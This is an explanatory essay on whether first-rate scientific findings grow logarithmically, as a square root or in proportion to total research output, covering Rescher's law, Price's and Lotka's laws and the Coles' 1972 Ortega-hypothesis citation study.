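# Logarithmic returns in science: how first-rate findings grow as total output grows

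## Why more research may not mean proportionally more important results

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns, under which the number of first-rate findings grows only as the logarithm of the total volume of research. Under this law, each tenfold increase in the number of papers adds the same number of important results. A milder claim is that important work grows as the square root of the total, and the simplest view is that it stays a constant share of everything published. Historians, sociologists and statisticians have debated these possibilities since the early 1960s, mostly by counting scientists, papers and citations, in a field called scientometrics.

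*Output* is the volume of research that scientists produce, usually counted in papers. The *stock* of output is everything published so far, and the *flow* is what one year adds to it. A *first-rate finding* is a result in the highest quality class. Much of the disagreement arises because studies define this class differently. The threshold can be a thousand citations or just one. *Thinning* is a fall in the share of first-rate findings within total output. It can happen even while the number of first-rate findings rises every year, if the number of ordinary papers grows faster.

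### Three curves

Suppose a field has 10,000 published papers, 100 of them first-rate, and grows a hundredfold to a million papers. Under the square-root law, the number of first-rate papers grows only tenfold, to 1,000, because 10 is the square root of 100. If it grew in proportion to the total, it would reach 10,000.

The base-10 logarithm of a number is how many tens must be multiplied together to reach it, so it is 2 for a hundred, 3 for a thousand and 6 for a million. Multiplying a number by ten always raises its logarithm by one, whether the step is from 10 to 100 or from 100,000 to a million. Doubling it always adds about 0.3. If the number of first-rate findings follows the logarithm of total output, each tenfold increase in output adds the same number of findings, and a hundredfold increase adds only twice that number.

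| Papers in stock | First-rate findings, proportional | First-rate findings, square root | First-rate findings, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 316 | 125 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 150 |

The step of 25 in the last column is arbitrary (25 times the base-10 logarithm of 10,000 gives the starting 100). Under Rescher's law, the steps must be equal, but their size has to be estimated from data. At the end, first-rate work is still 1 per cent of the total on the proportional curve, but 0.1 per cent on the square-root curve and 0.015 per cent on the logarithmic one.

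The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, whose work opened the debate, put the growth in the number of scientific journals at 5 per cent a year. He explained in *The Chicago lectures* that this rate doubles the number every 15 years and multiplies it by ten every 50. If papers grow at the same pace, the rows of the table are 50 years apart. On the square-root curve, the stock of first-rate findings still grows exponentially, but it doubles every 30 years while the number of papers doubles every 15. On the logarithmic curve, the growth is only linear. The field gains 25 first-rate findings every 50 years, or one every two years, although scientists at the end of a century are writing a hundred times as many papers a year as at the beginning.

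That last calculation applies the logarithmic law to the stock, meaning the cumulative totals of papers and first-rate findings. If the law applied to the flow instead, so that each year's first-rate findings followed the logarithm of that year's papers, the yearly count would keep rising slowly. When output grows exponentially, this choice determines whether discovery under the logarithmic law holds steady or speeds up, but it doesn't change the growth rate for the other two curves.

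### Price's argument of 1963

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price plotted the numbers of scientists, societies, journals and papers from the 1660s on and found that they had all grown exponentially. According to a June 1963 review in The New York Review of Books, he found that science as a whole doubles every ten to fifteen years, while the number of very good scientists and the amount of very good work double only every twenty. Price also proposed a general rule that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the total number of scientists.

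These two statements agree less closely than they seem to. If the elite grows as the square root of science as a whole, it takes exactly twice as long to double. A doubling time of twenty years for the elite therefore fits a square root only if science doubles every ten years. If science doubles every fifteen, the elite grows as the three-quarters power of the total, and a hundredfold growth in science would produce about 32 times as many good scientists, roughly three times the increase under a square root. Price's claim that the elite grows more slowly than science as a whole is therefore more secure than his exact exponent.

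Price combined the rule with a second claim, that the cost of research rises as the square of the number of scientists. By his reasoning, a country that wanted three times as many good scientists would need nine times as many scientists in all, at 81 times the cost. The United States was then spending about 2 per cent of its national product on research, so the new cost would be about 160 per cent of national product. Price's own figure, as the reviewer quotes it, was higher, at "more than double our entire Gross National Product."

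Price expected the exponential growth of science to stop, because two more orders of magnitude would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population" (quoted from his book in Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*). The curve had to flatten into an S, and by 1965 he thought he could see this happening in the figures for the United States and the Soviet Union from about 1950. He was wrong, at least for the world as a whole. *The Scientization of Science 1900–2020* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2025) credits him with discovering exponential growth but counts the predicted plateau as a mistake, and *Big Science* (Wang and Barabási, 2021) reports that the literature is still doubling every 12 years. His mistake doesn't undermine the claim about the elite, because the total can grow faster than the elite for as long as growth continues.

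### Price's law and Lotka's law

Merton and Garfield, in *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, recall that Price preferred to announce "laws" of the development of science where others would have spoken of hypotheses. Price's law, as it is now known, differs from the claim about growth, although both involve a square root. It states that, at a given time, half of the papers are written by a number of scientists equal to the square root of the total number of authors. In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) gave the example of a country with a million publishing scientists, where a thousand would account for half of the literature and, he guessed, for 70 to 80 per cent of its important content.

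This rests on an older finding by the statistician Alfred Lotka that the number of authors with *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*². *A foundational text in scientometrics* (2023) gives figures from Price's book in which, for every 100 scientists who publish one article in a career, 25 publish two, about 11 publish three and about six publish four.

In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), Price showed how his law follows from a distribution of this family. If the most prolific of *P* authors has written about *P* papers, the second *P*/2, the third *P*/3, and so on, then the running total of papers, counted from the top, grows as the logarithm of the rank. The top *r* authors have therefore written a share of the papers equal to log *r* / log *P*. When *r* is the square root of *P*, that share is one half, because the logarithm of a square root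 is half the logarithm of the number itself.

The premise is unrealistic for large populations. Among a million authors, the most prolific would have to write about a million papers, but the record that Price cites, by the entomologist T. D. A. Cockerell, is 3,904. Price recognised that this distribution is a limiting case and that real authors follow a steeper curve, on which the number of people with at least *n* papers falls nearly as 1/*n*². On that curve, the top ten authors in a field of 100 write about 40 per cent of the papers, the top hundred among 10,000 write about 14 per cent, and the top thousand among a million write about 4 per cent. The rule that the square root of the number of authors write half the papers is therefore passable for a small specialty but wrong by a factor of ten for a large country, which makes it a poor guide to what happens as science grows.

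The law has also done poorly in tests. *Price distribution* (Glänzel and Schubert, 1985) constructed the exact distribution that would satisfy it and found no empirical support for that distribution as a model of how much authors publish. *A characterization of distributions which satisfy Price's Law* (Egghe and Rousseau, 1986) proved that Zipf's and Mandelbrot's laws, two standard laws for ranked quantities, can satisfy Price's law only approximately. *Price and Rousseau* (Rousseau, 2002) called the law "too simple" and traced the demonstration of this to a 1976 article that Price himself co-authored.

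A more recent count shows that Price was right to suspect that important work is more concentrated than work in general, but had the size of the core badly wrong. Nintil's blog essay *Newton hypothesis* reports a 2014 study by Ioannidis and colleagues of some 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. Price's square-root rule would put the core at about 3,900 of them. The 150,000 or so who had published in every year were a far larger group, yet they accounted for only 40 per cent of the papers. They accounted for 87 per cent of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. The comparison with Price's rule is rough, because the most regular authors need not be the most prolific.

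Lotka's law has held up better. Nicholls (1987), in *The Lotka Hypothesis And Bibliometric Methodology*, reanalysed the earlier data sets by one consistent method and found that the law fit them surprisingly well. But Bensman and Smolinsky (2017), in *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, point out that Lotka drastically cut off his data at the productive end, where the elite are.

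### What a fixed bar does to the square root

Taken at face value, Lotka's law fixes the proportion of authors at each level of productivity, so it does not lead to a square-root law of growth. If the number of authors grows tenfold, there will be ten times as many with one paper and ten times as many with at least twenty. An elite defined by a fixed threshold therefore grows in proportion to the whole. The square root appears only if the threshold rises with the size of the population, as it does when "the elite" means whichever small group writes half of all papers. If Price's law is true, that elite grows as the square root by construction, but the counts above suggest that the law is not true.

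The answer therefore depends a good deal on whether the threshold for good science is fixed and how high it is. Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, applied a fixed threshold to American academic physics between 1963 and 1975 and found that the number of good scientists had grown in proportion to the total number of scientists, contrary to Price. However, their threshold was a single citation within three years of appointment, which tests whether newcomers contribute anything but is far too low to identify first-rate work.

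Returns also depend on whom growth brings in. If newcomers have the same mix of talent as existing scientists, important results should grow in proportion. If science recruited its best people early and each expansion reaches further down the ranking, returns fall, and Price's 1976 arithmetic gives an idea of how fast. In his limiting case, total successes (citations, say, or library loans) grow logarithmically with the number of people, so adding the second-ranked million to the top million raises the total by only about 5 per cent. Price had already suggested in 1965 that the logarithm of the number of authors might measure a field's "hard core" literature. He reasoned that going from one paper to two seems about as hard for an author as going from 100 to 200, so each doubling counts as an equal step. He offered this as a conjecture, by analogy with the psychology of sensation, and had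 no count of important results to test it against.

All of this concerns scientists, but the question is about findings. The same relation would hold for findings if each first-rate scientist produced about the same number of first-rate findings however large science became, but that assumption may well be false. Others have applied the square root directly to results. Furner (2002), in *Rousseau's law*, reproduces a passage linked to Rescher's *Scientific Progress* (1978) in which the volume of "really 'important' production" is the square root of total production. The passage credits the idea to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, although nobody seems to have found where he wrote it.

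### Growth and dependence

The discussion so far concerns the *growth claim*, which is about how many more first-rate findings follow from more output. A separate *dependence claim* is about whether first-rate work draws on ordinary work or only on other first-rate work. The Ortega hypothesis is that major advances rest on many modest contributions. The opposing view, called the Newton hypothesis, is that they rest on the earlier work of a few outstanding scientists. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole argued against the Ortega hypothesis in 1972.

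People often confuse the question of whether first-rate findings grow logarithmically with the question of whether the ordinary papers were needed, but answering one does not settle the other. In the earlier example of a field with a million papers and 150 first-rate findings, growth has been logarithmic and first-rate findings have become a much smaller share of output. That curve would look the same whether or not the important findings depended on the ordinary papers. If the 150 drew only on one another, the field could have done without the other 999,850 papers, provided that somebody could have told in advance which ones those were. If the 150 drew on thousands of routine measurements and failed attempts, the ordinary papers were needed to produce them, and a government that cut those papers to save money would lose the important findings as well.

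The fact that papers cite earlier papers is weak evidence that important results grow in proportion to total output. Price estimated in 1965 that the average paper receives about one citation a year and that a new paper cites about twelve others, which gives growth of about 8 per cent a year. A literature can sustain that growth indefinitely with ordinary papers alone.

AI systems that produce research make both claims practical questions. In Price's figures, output took half a century to grow tenfold, and the number of scientists grew at the same rate. A system that writes papers or proofs can raise output without adding scientists. The shortage of gifted people, which is the natural explanation for a slow-growing elite, may then matter less, or it may shift to the people who choose the problems and check the answers. The proportional curve also depends on machine-made papers having the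 same mix of quality as human ones, which we can't assume. Suppose the next tenfold increase consisted entirely of competent, ordinary papers. It would contain no first-rate findings, and its value for discovery would depend entirely on whether someone doing first-rate work could use them.

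## Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

Nicholas Rescher taught philosophy at the University of Pittsburgh and wrote about a hundred books, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher (1928—)*. He set out the law of logarithmic returns in *Scientific Progress* (1978) and returned to it in *Epistemology* (2003) and *Epistemetrics* (2006), a book on how to measure knowledge. One of his two arguments for the law starts from the history of science, in which papers and spending have grown exponentially while great discoveries, he believed, have come at a steady rate. The other starts from a definition of important information.

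Both arguments end in the formula K = log I. I is the volume of information in a field, which Rescher estimates by the size of its literature, and K is the amount of real knowledge in the field. But K is a number of discoveries in the historical argument and a sum of percentage increases in the other, so proving the formula for one meaning of K would not prove it for both.

### The argument from history

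In *Epistemology*, Rescher estimated that the scientific literature grew by about 5 per cent a year, the same rate Price gave. The number of American scientists had grown by 6 per cent a year for most of the twentieth century, and American spending on research and development by about 10 per cent a year after the Second World War. The British Isles had 11 physics laboratories in the early 1870s and more than 300 by the mid-1930s, doubling every thirteen years. By the mid-1970s, scientists were publishing some 600,000 papers a year in 30,000 journals, adding to an existing stock of about 10 million.

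Rescher held that first-rate discoveries kept arriving at about the same rate throughout. He judged whether a discovery was first-rate by how much else scientists would have to give up if they had to withdraw it. He compared this measure to the Richter scale for earthquakes, with levels that ranged from rewriting the whole textbook to rewriting a chapter, a paragraph or only a footnote.

When output grows exponentially, its logarithm rises by a constant amount every year. If the total number of discoveries also rises by a constant amount every year, it is proportional to the logarithm of output, as the law states.

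The weak premise is that discoveries have come at a steady rate. As evidence, Rescher pointed to the size of encyclopedias and general textbooks, the number of Nobel Prizes, academy memberships and honorary degrees, and the number of branches into which scholars divide each science. Several of these would hold fairly steady whatever scientists discovered. The Nobel committees give at most one prize in each field each year, academies limit how many members they elect, and textbooks have to be short enough to get through in a course. A list of the discoveries a prize committee thought best can't show whether there are more good ones than there used to be.

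The number of branches has no such cap, and in Rescher's own figures its growth rate seems to depend on how finely one divides the field. When the US National Science Foundation began its register of scientific personnel in 1954, it divided physics into 12 areas and 90 specialties. By 1970 there were 16 areas and 210 specialties. The specialties had grown by a little over 5 per cent a year, as fast as the literature. The areas had grown much more slowly, by a third over the whole period, a rate that would double them in just under forty years. Neither number is a count of discoveries, and two dates from one register are thin evidence.

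Even a perfect count of first-rate discoveries would not show that their number depends on total output. When output grows at a constant percentage rate, its logarithm rises steadily with time, so anything else that accumulates steadily will appear to follow it. The number of American presidential elections, for example, is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of scientific papers. If first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to output, the formula will fit the past perfectly but will not predict what more research would bring.

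Separating these possibilities requires fields or periods that grew at different rates. Under the logarithmic law, the number of new discoveries in a year depends on the percentage by which the stock of papers grew, not on the size of the stock. A field growing at 10 per cent a year should yield about twice as many discoveries as when it grew at 5 per cent. Most of Rescher's evidence came from steady growth at one rate, which cannot test this.

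Rescher saw part of the difficulty and conceded in a note that the law explains the historical pattern while the pattern in turn supports the law. He didn't think this circle was vicious, since scientists often support a hypothesis by what it explains, but he accepted that the law also needed some predictive power. He looked for it in his forecast that progress would slow once science stopped growing.

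### The argument from a definition

Rescher's other argument rests on a distinction between information and knowledge, and doesn't require counting discoveries. In *Asking for More Than Truth*, the opening chapter of *Epistemetrics*, he imagined someone who puts the population of Shanghai at more than ten and less than ten billion, which is correct but useless. Knowledge has to be informative as well as true, so a field can contain much less knowledge than text.

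In *Epistemology*, Rescher turned this into a formula. The significance of new information is the ratio of what it adds to what is already there, ΔI/I, and an item counts as knowledge if this ratio reaches some fixed threshold *q*. Adding up dI/I over the whole growth of the literature gives the integral of 1/I, which is the logarithm of I.

To do the same thing in steps, let *q* be 10 per cent and start with a field of 10,000 papers. The field gains one unit of knowledge when scientists have added 1,000 papers. The next unit takes 1,100 papers and the one after that 1,210, because the field keeps growing. After 24 units the field has almost 100,000 papers, and another 24 bring it close to a million. Changing *q* changes how many units a tenfold increase yields, but every tenfold increase still yields the same number. The earlier table of three curves has 25 findings for each tenfold increase,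 which corresponds to a *q* of just under 10 per cent.

The arithmetic is right, but the result follows from the definition. Anything that grows can be divided into successive increases of 10 per cent, and the number of increases always grows with the logarithm of the total. If publishers expanded the literature from 10,000 to 100,000 papers by reprinting old ones, K would rise by the same 24 units. Because the rule holds for any possible literature, we cannot use it to determine how many important findings the actual one contains.

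Applying the threshold to papers one at a time causes a further problem, because it would stop the growth of knowledge very early in the history of any field. Even with *q* at 1 per cent, a single paper, however brilliant, can pass only while the literature holds no more than 100 papers. In Rescher's stock of 10 million, a 1 per cent addition is 100,000 papers, or about two months of the world's output at the rate he gives. The integral avoids this problem only because it counts every paper's contribution, however small, and so ignores the threshold.

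So only blocks of papers can pass. Grouping a founding paper with the literature it set off is a natural way to form a block, but it makes importance depend on how much people went on to write. The formula also gives no way to tell such a block from two months of routine work.

Rescher's earthquake standard would do better here, because a short paper can force scientists to rewrite a great deal. It is also much closer to what people mean by a major discovery. But the logarithm does not follow from that standard. A constant share of papers could each overturn 1 per cent of what scientists believed, and major discoveries would then grow in proportion to output. Rescher uses both standards in the same chapter of *Epistemology*, although his logarithm comes from the one based on volume.

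Rescher also reached the logarithm by counting possibilities. In a game of twenty questions, each yes-or-no question doubles the number of objects that the answers can tell apart, so *n* questions distinguish 2 to the power *n* descriptions. On this view, each new question adds one unit of knowledge and doubles the information. That is correct for possible descriptions, but a literature contains only the ones that somebody wrote down, and scientists do not publish a paper for every possible combination of properties.

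The difference shows when two fields are combined. Rescher says that their knowledge adds up, but to get this from the logarithm he has to multiply their information, whereas the numbers of papers add. If one field has 10,000 papers and another has 100,000, their logarithms are 4 and 5, which add up to 9. Together the fields have 110,000 papers, with a logarithm of only about 5.04. So if each specialty follows the law with the same constant, the science that contains them cannot also follow it with that constant.

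This matters a good deal if new specialties keep appearing, but little if their number stays fixed, since a larger constant for the whole science would then absorb the difference. If each specialty produced first-rate findings at a steady rate and the number of specialties doubled every thirteen years, as it did in the physics register, the yearly total of first-rate findings would also double every thirteen years. Rescher knew that moving from single fields to science as a whole raised a problem, and *Scientific Progress* has a chapter on it that also covers how disciplines split and multiply.

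His example from old manuscripts also suggests proportional rather than logarithmic growth. If a scholar needs only 70 per cent of the letters to recover a phrase, 70 per cent of the phrases to recover a sentence and 70 per cent of the sentences to recover the message, then about a third of the letters are enough. Much of the text is therefore redundant, but the necessary share is constant, so a manuscript ten times as long would contain ten times as many necessary letters.

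Rescher found another logarithm in an idea of the physicist Pierre Duhem, that a claim can gain precision only by losing certainty. We may judge that a tree is about 25 feet tall, but we can be completely sure only that it is between an inch and 100 yards. If precision times certainty can never exceed a constant, the achievable combinations lie under a curve *y* = *c*/*x*, and the area under it grows as the logarithm of *x*. Rescher takes this area as the size of our high-quality information. But *x* here is a degree of precision, not a number of papers, so the result does not apply directly to the growth of a literature.

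On a more sympathetic reading, the ratio dI/I may be a poor way to count findings but still a reasonable measure of what new information is worth to people who already have a lot. Rescher quotes the historian Edward Gibbon, who observed that a year is a tenth of our remembered life at twenty and only a fortieth at fifty. He also mentions the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed that the value of extra money depends on how much one already has. On this reading, the law describes how much each addition changes the whole. It may well be right about that, but it doesn't determine how many first-rate findings there are.

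### Levels of quality

Rescher applied the logarithmic law only to first-rate work. Rescher (2006), in *Quality Retardation*, a later chapter of *Epistemetrics*, argued that higher classes of work are smaller and that their growth rate falls step by step as the standard rises. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, traces the mathematical version to *Scientific Progress*. In this version, the lower classes grow as powers of total output, with exponents such as 0.75 or 0.5 (the square-root law), and the first-rate class grows as the logarithm. A smaller exponent, such as 0.25, describes a more select class.

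Here is what happens when total output rises from 10,000 papers to 100,000:

| Class of work | At 10,000 papers | At 100,000 papers | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Exponent 0.75 | 1,000 | 5,623 | 5.6 |
| Exponent 0.5 | 100 | 316 | 3.2 |
| Exponent 0.25 | 10 | 18 | 1.8 |
| First-rate (base-10 logarithm) | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |

The growth factors matter more than the counts, since a real field would need its own constant in each row. With the next tenfold increase in output, the powers grow by the same factor as before, while the logarithm goes from 5 to 6, so its factor falls to 1.2.

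If output doubles every fifteen years, the three power classes double every 20, 30 and 60 years. The thirty-year figure agrees with *Epistemology*, where Rescher gives "perhaps thirty years" as the doubling time of important results.

The scale therefore has a break at the top. Wagner-Döbler notes that the powers and the logarithm are not mathematically equivalent, and the difference is larger than the table suggests. When output grows exponentially, any power of it also grows exponentially, however small the exponent, but its logarithm grows linearly. So in Rescher's view, very important findings can keep growing exponentially while first-rate ones grow only linearly. It isn't obvious why the law should change form between these two levels.

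It would also be hard to detect. If the top class grew as output to the power 0.1, a tenfold increase in papers would multiply first-rate findings by 1.26, compared with 1.25 for the logarithm in the table. Half a century of data could not distinguish between those two numbers. After four tenfold increases, or about two hundred years, the power would have multiplied the findings by 2.5 and the logarithm by 2. That gap would be visible in principle, but opinions about what counts as first-rate would probably have shifted by more in the meantime. Historical tests, such as Wagner-Döbler's own on the nineteenth century, can more easily show slow growth in the top class than logarithmic growth.

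Rescher mixed up the levels in *Epistemology*, where he twice writes, "To double knowledge we must quadruple information." This is true of results that follow the square-root law, because quadrupling a number doubles its square root. But under K = log I, doubling K means squaring I. A stock of 10,000 papers has a logarithm of 4. Quadrupling the stock to 40,000 raises the logarithm only to 4.6, and raising it to 8 would take 100 million papers. At Rescher's rate of growth, a fourfold increase takes thirty years, while a ten-thousandfold increase takes about two hundred.

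A table in the same chapter contradicts the sentence. There Rescher takes K to be the logarithm of I/10, so 1,000 items of information contain 2 units of knowledge and 100,000 items contain 4. Knowledge doubles when information grows a hundredfold. The slip is easy to correct, but anyone who uses the quadrupling rule as a summary of Rescher's law is using a much more optimistic law.

The law keeps its logarithmic form if we replace I with a power of I, because the logarithm of a power of I is a multiple of the logarithm of I. If we count only important papers as output, and these grow as the square root of all papers, first-rate findings still follow the logarithm, but a tenfold increase in important papers adds twice as many findings as a tenfold increase in all papers. The form also stays the same if we count money instead, provided that spending grows as some power of the number of papers.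 Rescher makes this point in a note about the square-root law. It is an advantage because we don't first have to settle how to measure effort, although we do have to settle how to measure the findings.

### Measuring importance by space and citations

In *Epistemetrics*, Rescher proposed two signs of a finding's importance: the space it takes up in accounts of its subject, and the number of times other works cite it. He based the first on the idea of an ideal treatise, which organises a whole subject and gives each part the room it deserves. He based the second on the idea that concepts and theories are tools, which we can judge by how often people have occasion to use them.

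A reviewer of the book found this artificial. A tool that does one job nothing else can do is surely no less important than a tool with many substitutes, even if people use the second more often. Scientists' citations also depend on politics and fashion, and an author may cite someone at length to expose him as a charlatan. Rescher could reply that he means the references in an ideal treatise, which would be free of such distortions. But the reviewer pointed out that somebody has to decide what is important before writing the ideal treatise, and no count of citations could show that decision to be wrong.

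Measuring a finding's importance by the space it takes up has another problem. If a first-rate finding must fill at least 1 per cent of the standard account, there can never be more than 100 of them at a time, however large the literature becomes. If it must fill at least a page, the number depends on how long a book publishers are willing to print. Neither rule produces logarithmic growth by itself, and Rescher did not believe in a ceiling like the one the first rule sets.

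The same reviewer suspected that the meaning of "knowledge" changes as the book goes on. Sometimes it means truth that improves our understanding, sometimes information organised into a system, and sometimes just high-quality information. The suspicion seems fair, and it also applies to *Epistemology*, where knowledge is a set of great discoveries in one passage and a number of yes-or-no answers in another. A logarithmic law that holds for one of these meanings doesn't necessarily hold for the others.

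Some of these objections do less damage to a law of growth than to a ranking of individual findings. Rescher offered citations only as an approximation. If a tenth of the most cited papers in every period were worthless, every total would be too high by the same proportion, and the shape of the curve would not change. An error that varies with the size of the literature is more serious. For example, if authors cite more papers as the literature grows, more papers will pass any fixed number of citations, and important work will seem to have grown faster than it did.

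### Why each discovery costs more than the last

Rescher also offered an explanation of why returns should fall that does not depend on his definition of significance. Part of his explanation is that scientists try simple theories first, because these are easier to work with, and give them up only when new observations rule them out. The theories that replace them tend to be more complicated, take longer to learn and need more evidence to test.

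The reviewer doubted that this always happens, since a new concept can remove many old complications, and gave electromagnetic theory as a possible example. Rescher allowed for such local simplifications but thought that science as a whole becomes more complex. One of his examples was the number of fundamental constants in physics. Newton's physics had one, the nineteenth century added a second, and the twentieth added six more.

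The other part concerns instruments and leads to the logarithm more directly. Scientists can make only so many important discoveries with a given generation of equipment. To make more, they need higher energies, more extreme temperatures or more exact measurements, and each new level costs much more than the one before. In *Scientific Progress*, Rescher called this an arms race against nature.

Suppose each generation of instruments costs ten times as much as the last and makes ten first-rate findings possible. If the first generation costs $1 million, the first four together cost $1.111 billion and yield 40 findings. The fifth costs $10 billion and yields ten more. The number of first-rate findings therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of total spending, rising by ten each time spending rises about tenfold.

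Unlike the argument from the definition, this one could turn out to be false, which is a point in its favour. It holds only if the cost of equipment rises by a constant factor from one generation to the next and each generation yields about the same number of findings. If each generation yielded twice as many as the one before, the total in the example would grow roughly as the 0.3 power of spending, which is slow but much faster than a logarithm. The cost of equipment can also fall. Computing has become far cheaper over several decades, and a field that depends on it may reach the next level for less than it paid for the last. The explanation fits particle physics better than mathematics, because the next discovery in particle physics often needs a larger machine.

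Rescher's favourite comparison was with pumping the air out of a container. Removing the first 90 per cent takes about as much effort as removing the next 9 per cent, or the 0.9 per cent after that. This illustrates falling returns, but the returns fall more severely than under his own law, because the total air removed can never exceed what was in the container, whereas a logarithm grows without limit.

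Rescher's forecast follows from the formula. If effort levels off, scientists publish the same number of papers each year, so the total grows linearly and knowledge grows as the logarithm of time. The rate of discovery then falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed.

A field with a million papers that keeps growing by 5 per cent a year will reach 10 million in about fifty years. If its output instead stays at 50,000 new papers a year, that tenfold increase will take 180 years, and the next will take 1,800. With 25 first-rate findings per tenfold increase, as assumed earlier, the average wait for each one rises from about two years to seven, and later to 72. First-rate findings never stop, since the logarithm has no upper limit, but the waits between them keep getting longer.

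Rescher thought this slowdown was inevitable because no society can let science take a growing share of its resources for ever. He expected later generations to look back on the five hundred years from about 1650 as a distinct period, like the Bronze Age. But the world's literature has so far kept growing exponentially. If output does level off, the logarithmic law can be tested in a way that exponential growth did not allow. The law predicts that first-rate findings will then become rarer from year to year, whereas they should keep coming as often as before if they are a constant share of papers or arrive at a steady rate for reasons unconnected with output.

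## The Cole brothers and the Ortega hypothesis

Rescher believed that first-rate findings grow much more slowly than total output, but his law leaves open whether science needs the rest of that output. In 1972 the American sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tried to settle this question by looking at whose work physicists cited.

The Coles began with a remark by the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* that experimental science owed much of its progress to "the work of men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". He compared the typical scientist to a bee in the cell of its hive. The Coles took him to mean that average scientists make many small discoveries, without which great scientists could not make the large ones. Jonathan Cole quoted the passage in his 1969 dissertation and named the idea the "Ortega hypothesis" in an article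 the next year.

Ortega might not have recognised the hypothesis named after him. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, went back to his book and found that he counted every modern scientist among the masses, without dividing them into great and average. He did so because each knows one narrow speciality and little else, and he called such a person a "learned ignoramus". The passage does say that most scientists help science to advance, but it doesn't say that great scientists build on their small discoveries.

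The Coles also left out several sentences from the middle of the quotation without marking the gap. In them, Ortega explained that much of the necessary work in physics and biology is "mechanical work of the mind" that almost anybody could do, and that a scientist with a reliable method could get plenty of results without really understanding it. On this view, science needs the work but not any particular person to do it, and the Coles came to a very similar conclusion.

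### The 1972 study

The Coles reported their results in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, published in *Science* in 1972. According to the blog Nintil, they chose 84 physicists and took the most cited paper by each. They then used three measures to check how eminent the authors cited in those papers were.

| Group of cited authors | Share of the field | Share of the references |
|---|---|---|
| In one of the top nine departments | 21% | 60% |
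| With more than 60 citations | 8% | 43% |
| With at least one award | 26% | 70% |

The first and third rows compare references with numbers of physicists, but Nintil describes the 8 per cent in the second row as a share of papers. Physicists with an award received between six and seven times as many of the references per head as physicists without one. For the top departments, the ratio was between five and six.

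The Coles then took the ten most cited papers in *Physical Review* and found that the authors they cited also had far more citations than the average author. The same was true of the authors cited in less successful papers. The Coles concluded that even physicists whose own work had little impact relied mainly on a small elite.

The Coles looked for evidence that citations identify good physicists by examining Nobel laureates. Those who won the physics prize between 1955 and 1965 averaged 58 citations in the 1961 *Science Citation Index*, an annual count of who cites whom, compared with 5.5 for other scientists. The prize itself might have attracted the citations, so the Coles separated the laureates who already had it from those who would win it later. The future winners had more citations, averaging 62 compared with 42. This is good evidence that physicists cite the people whose work they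 admire, but weaker evidence about what went into any particular paper, since authors can cite work they admire without having needed it.

The ratios also exaggerate how selective physicists were, because eminent scientists tend to write more papers. An author who picked references at random would cite someone with six papers six times as often as someone with one. In the count by Ioannidis and colleagues, the 1 per cent of authors who published most regularly wrote about 40 per cent of the papers, so random citing would give them about 40 per cent of the references. A fairer test would have compared the elite's share of the references with its share of the papers, and the Coles would probably have found a smaller gap.

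The second row of the table has a further problem, because it uses citations to measure both eminence and influence. Suppose a field has one physicist with 60 citations and nine with five each. The first has 57 per cent of the citations, so about 57 per cent of the references in a typical batch of papers will be to his work, regardless of the quality of those papers. The result for less successful papers in *Physical Review* is what one would expect from this arithmetic. It confirms that a few physicists receive a large share of the citations, but to show that important papers have special sources, the Coles needed to find that important and ordinary papers differ in whom they cite. The rows for departments and awards have less of this problem.

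The elite looks larger or smaller depending on where one draws the line. A quarter of all physicists had an award, and more than half of the references in the 84 papers went to people outside the most cited group, although the article's subtitle says that "only a few scientists contribute to scientific progress".

Even so, the Coles drew the "tentative conclusion" that science might advance just as fast with fewer people in it. They noted that 80 per cent of the papers in *Physical Review* for 1963 had four citations or fewer in the 1966 index, and 47 per cent had one or none. They thought fewer recruits should share more generous resources, and they did not want to cut science funding. They limited their claims to physics until somebody had tested other fields.

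Within a month, Dixon (1972) left out most of this caution in *Shoddy research*, a science column in *The Spectator*. He wrote that the Coles had "shattered" the usual defence of mediocre research and shown that a great many papers had no influence at all, and he asked why the number of unproductive scientists shouldn't be curbed. The figures from *Physical Review* can't support such strong claims. They cover citations from a single year, and Price estimated that the average paper receives only about one citation a year. A paper with one citation in 1966 was therefore ordinary, and at that rate it would have ten after a decade.

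### Repeating the test in other fields

Other sociologists soon applied the method to other fields. Kretschmer and Müller (1990), in *A Contribution to the Dispute on the Ortega Hypothesis*, report that Green in criminology (1981) and Oromaner in American sociology (1985) found the same pattern as the Coles. Oromaner found few average scholars among those cited in five of the most cited sociological articles. He recognised that, without the reference lists of average and minor articles, he could not tell whether influential authors chose their sources differently from everyone else.

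Snizek (1986) found that physicists in the Netherlands also favoured eminent authors, but the preference was "not of a magnitude to warrant complete rejection of the Ortega hypothesis". Dutch physicists with longer careers tended to cite less-cited authors. The standardised coefficient was −0.24, so physicists whose careers were one standard deviation longer cited authors whose citation counts were, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. If eminence generally comes with experience, as Snizek assumed, the most eminent physicists relied on the elite less than their juniors did. That assumption is doubtful, since many physicists have long careers without becoming eminent.

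Kretschmer and Müller measured eminence by number of publications instead of citations. In journals of philosophy, psychiatry and physics from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, they found that authors tended to cite others with about as many publications as themselves. This was true of average authors as well as prolific ones, which doesn't fit the Coles' picture of a whole profession looking up to the same few people. A fourth journal, in social psychology, showed no such pattern.

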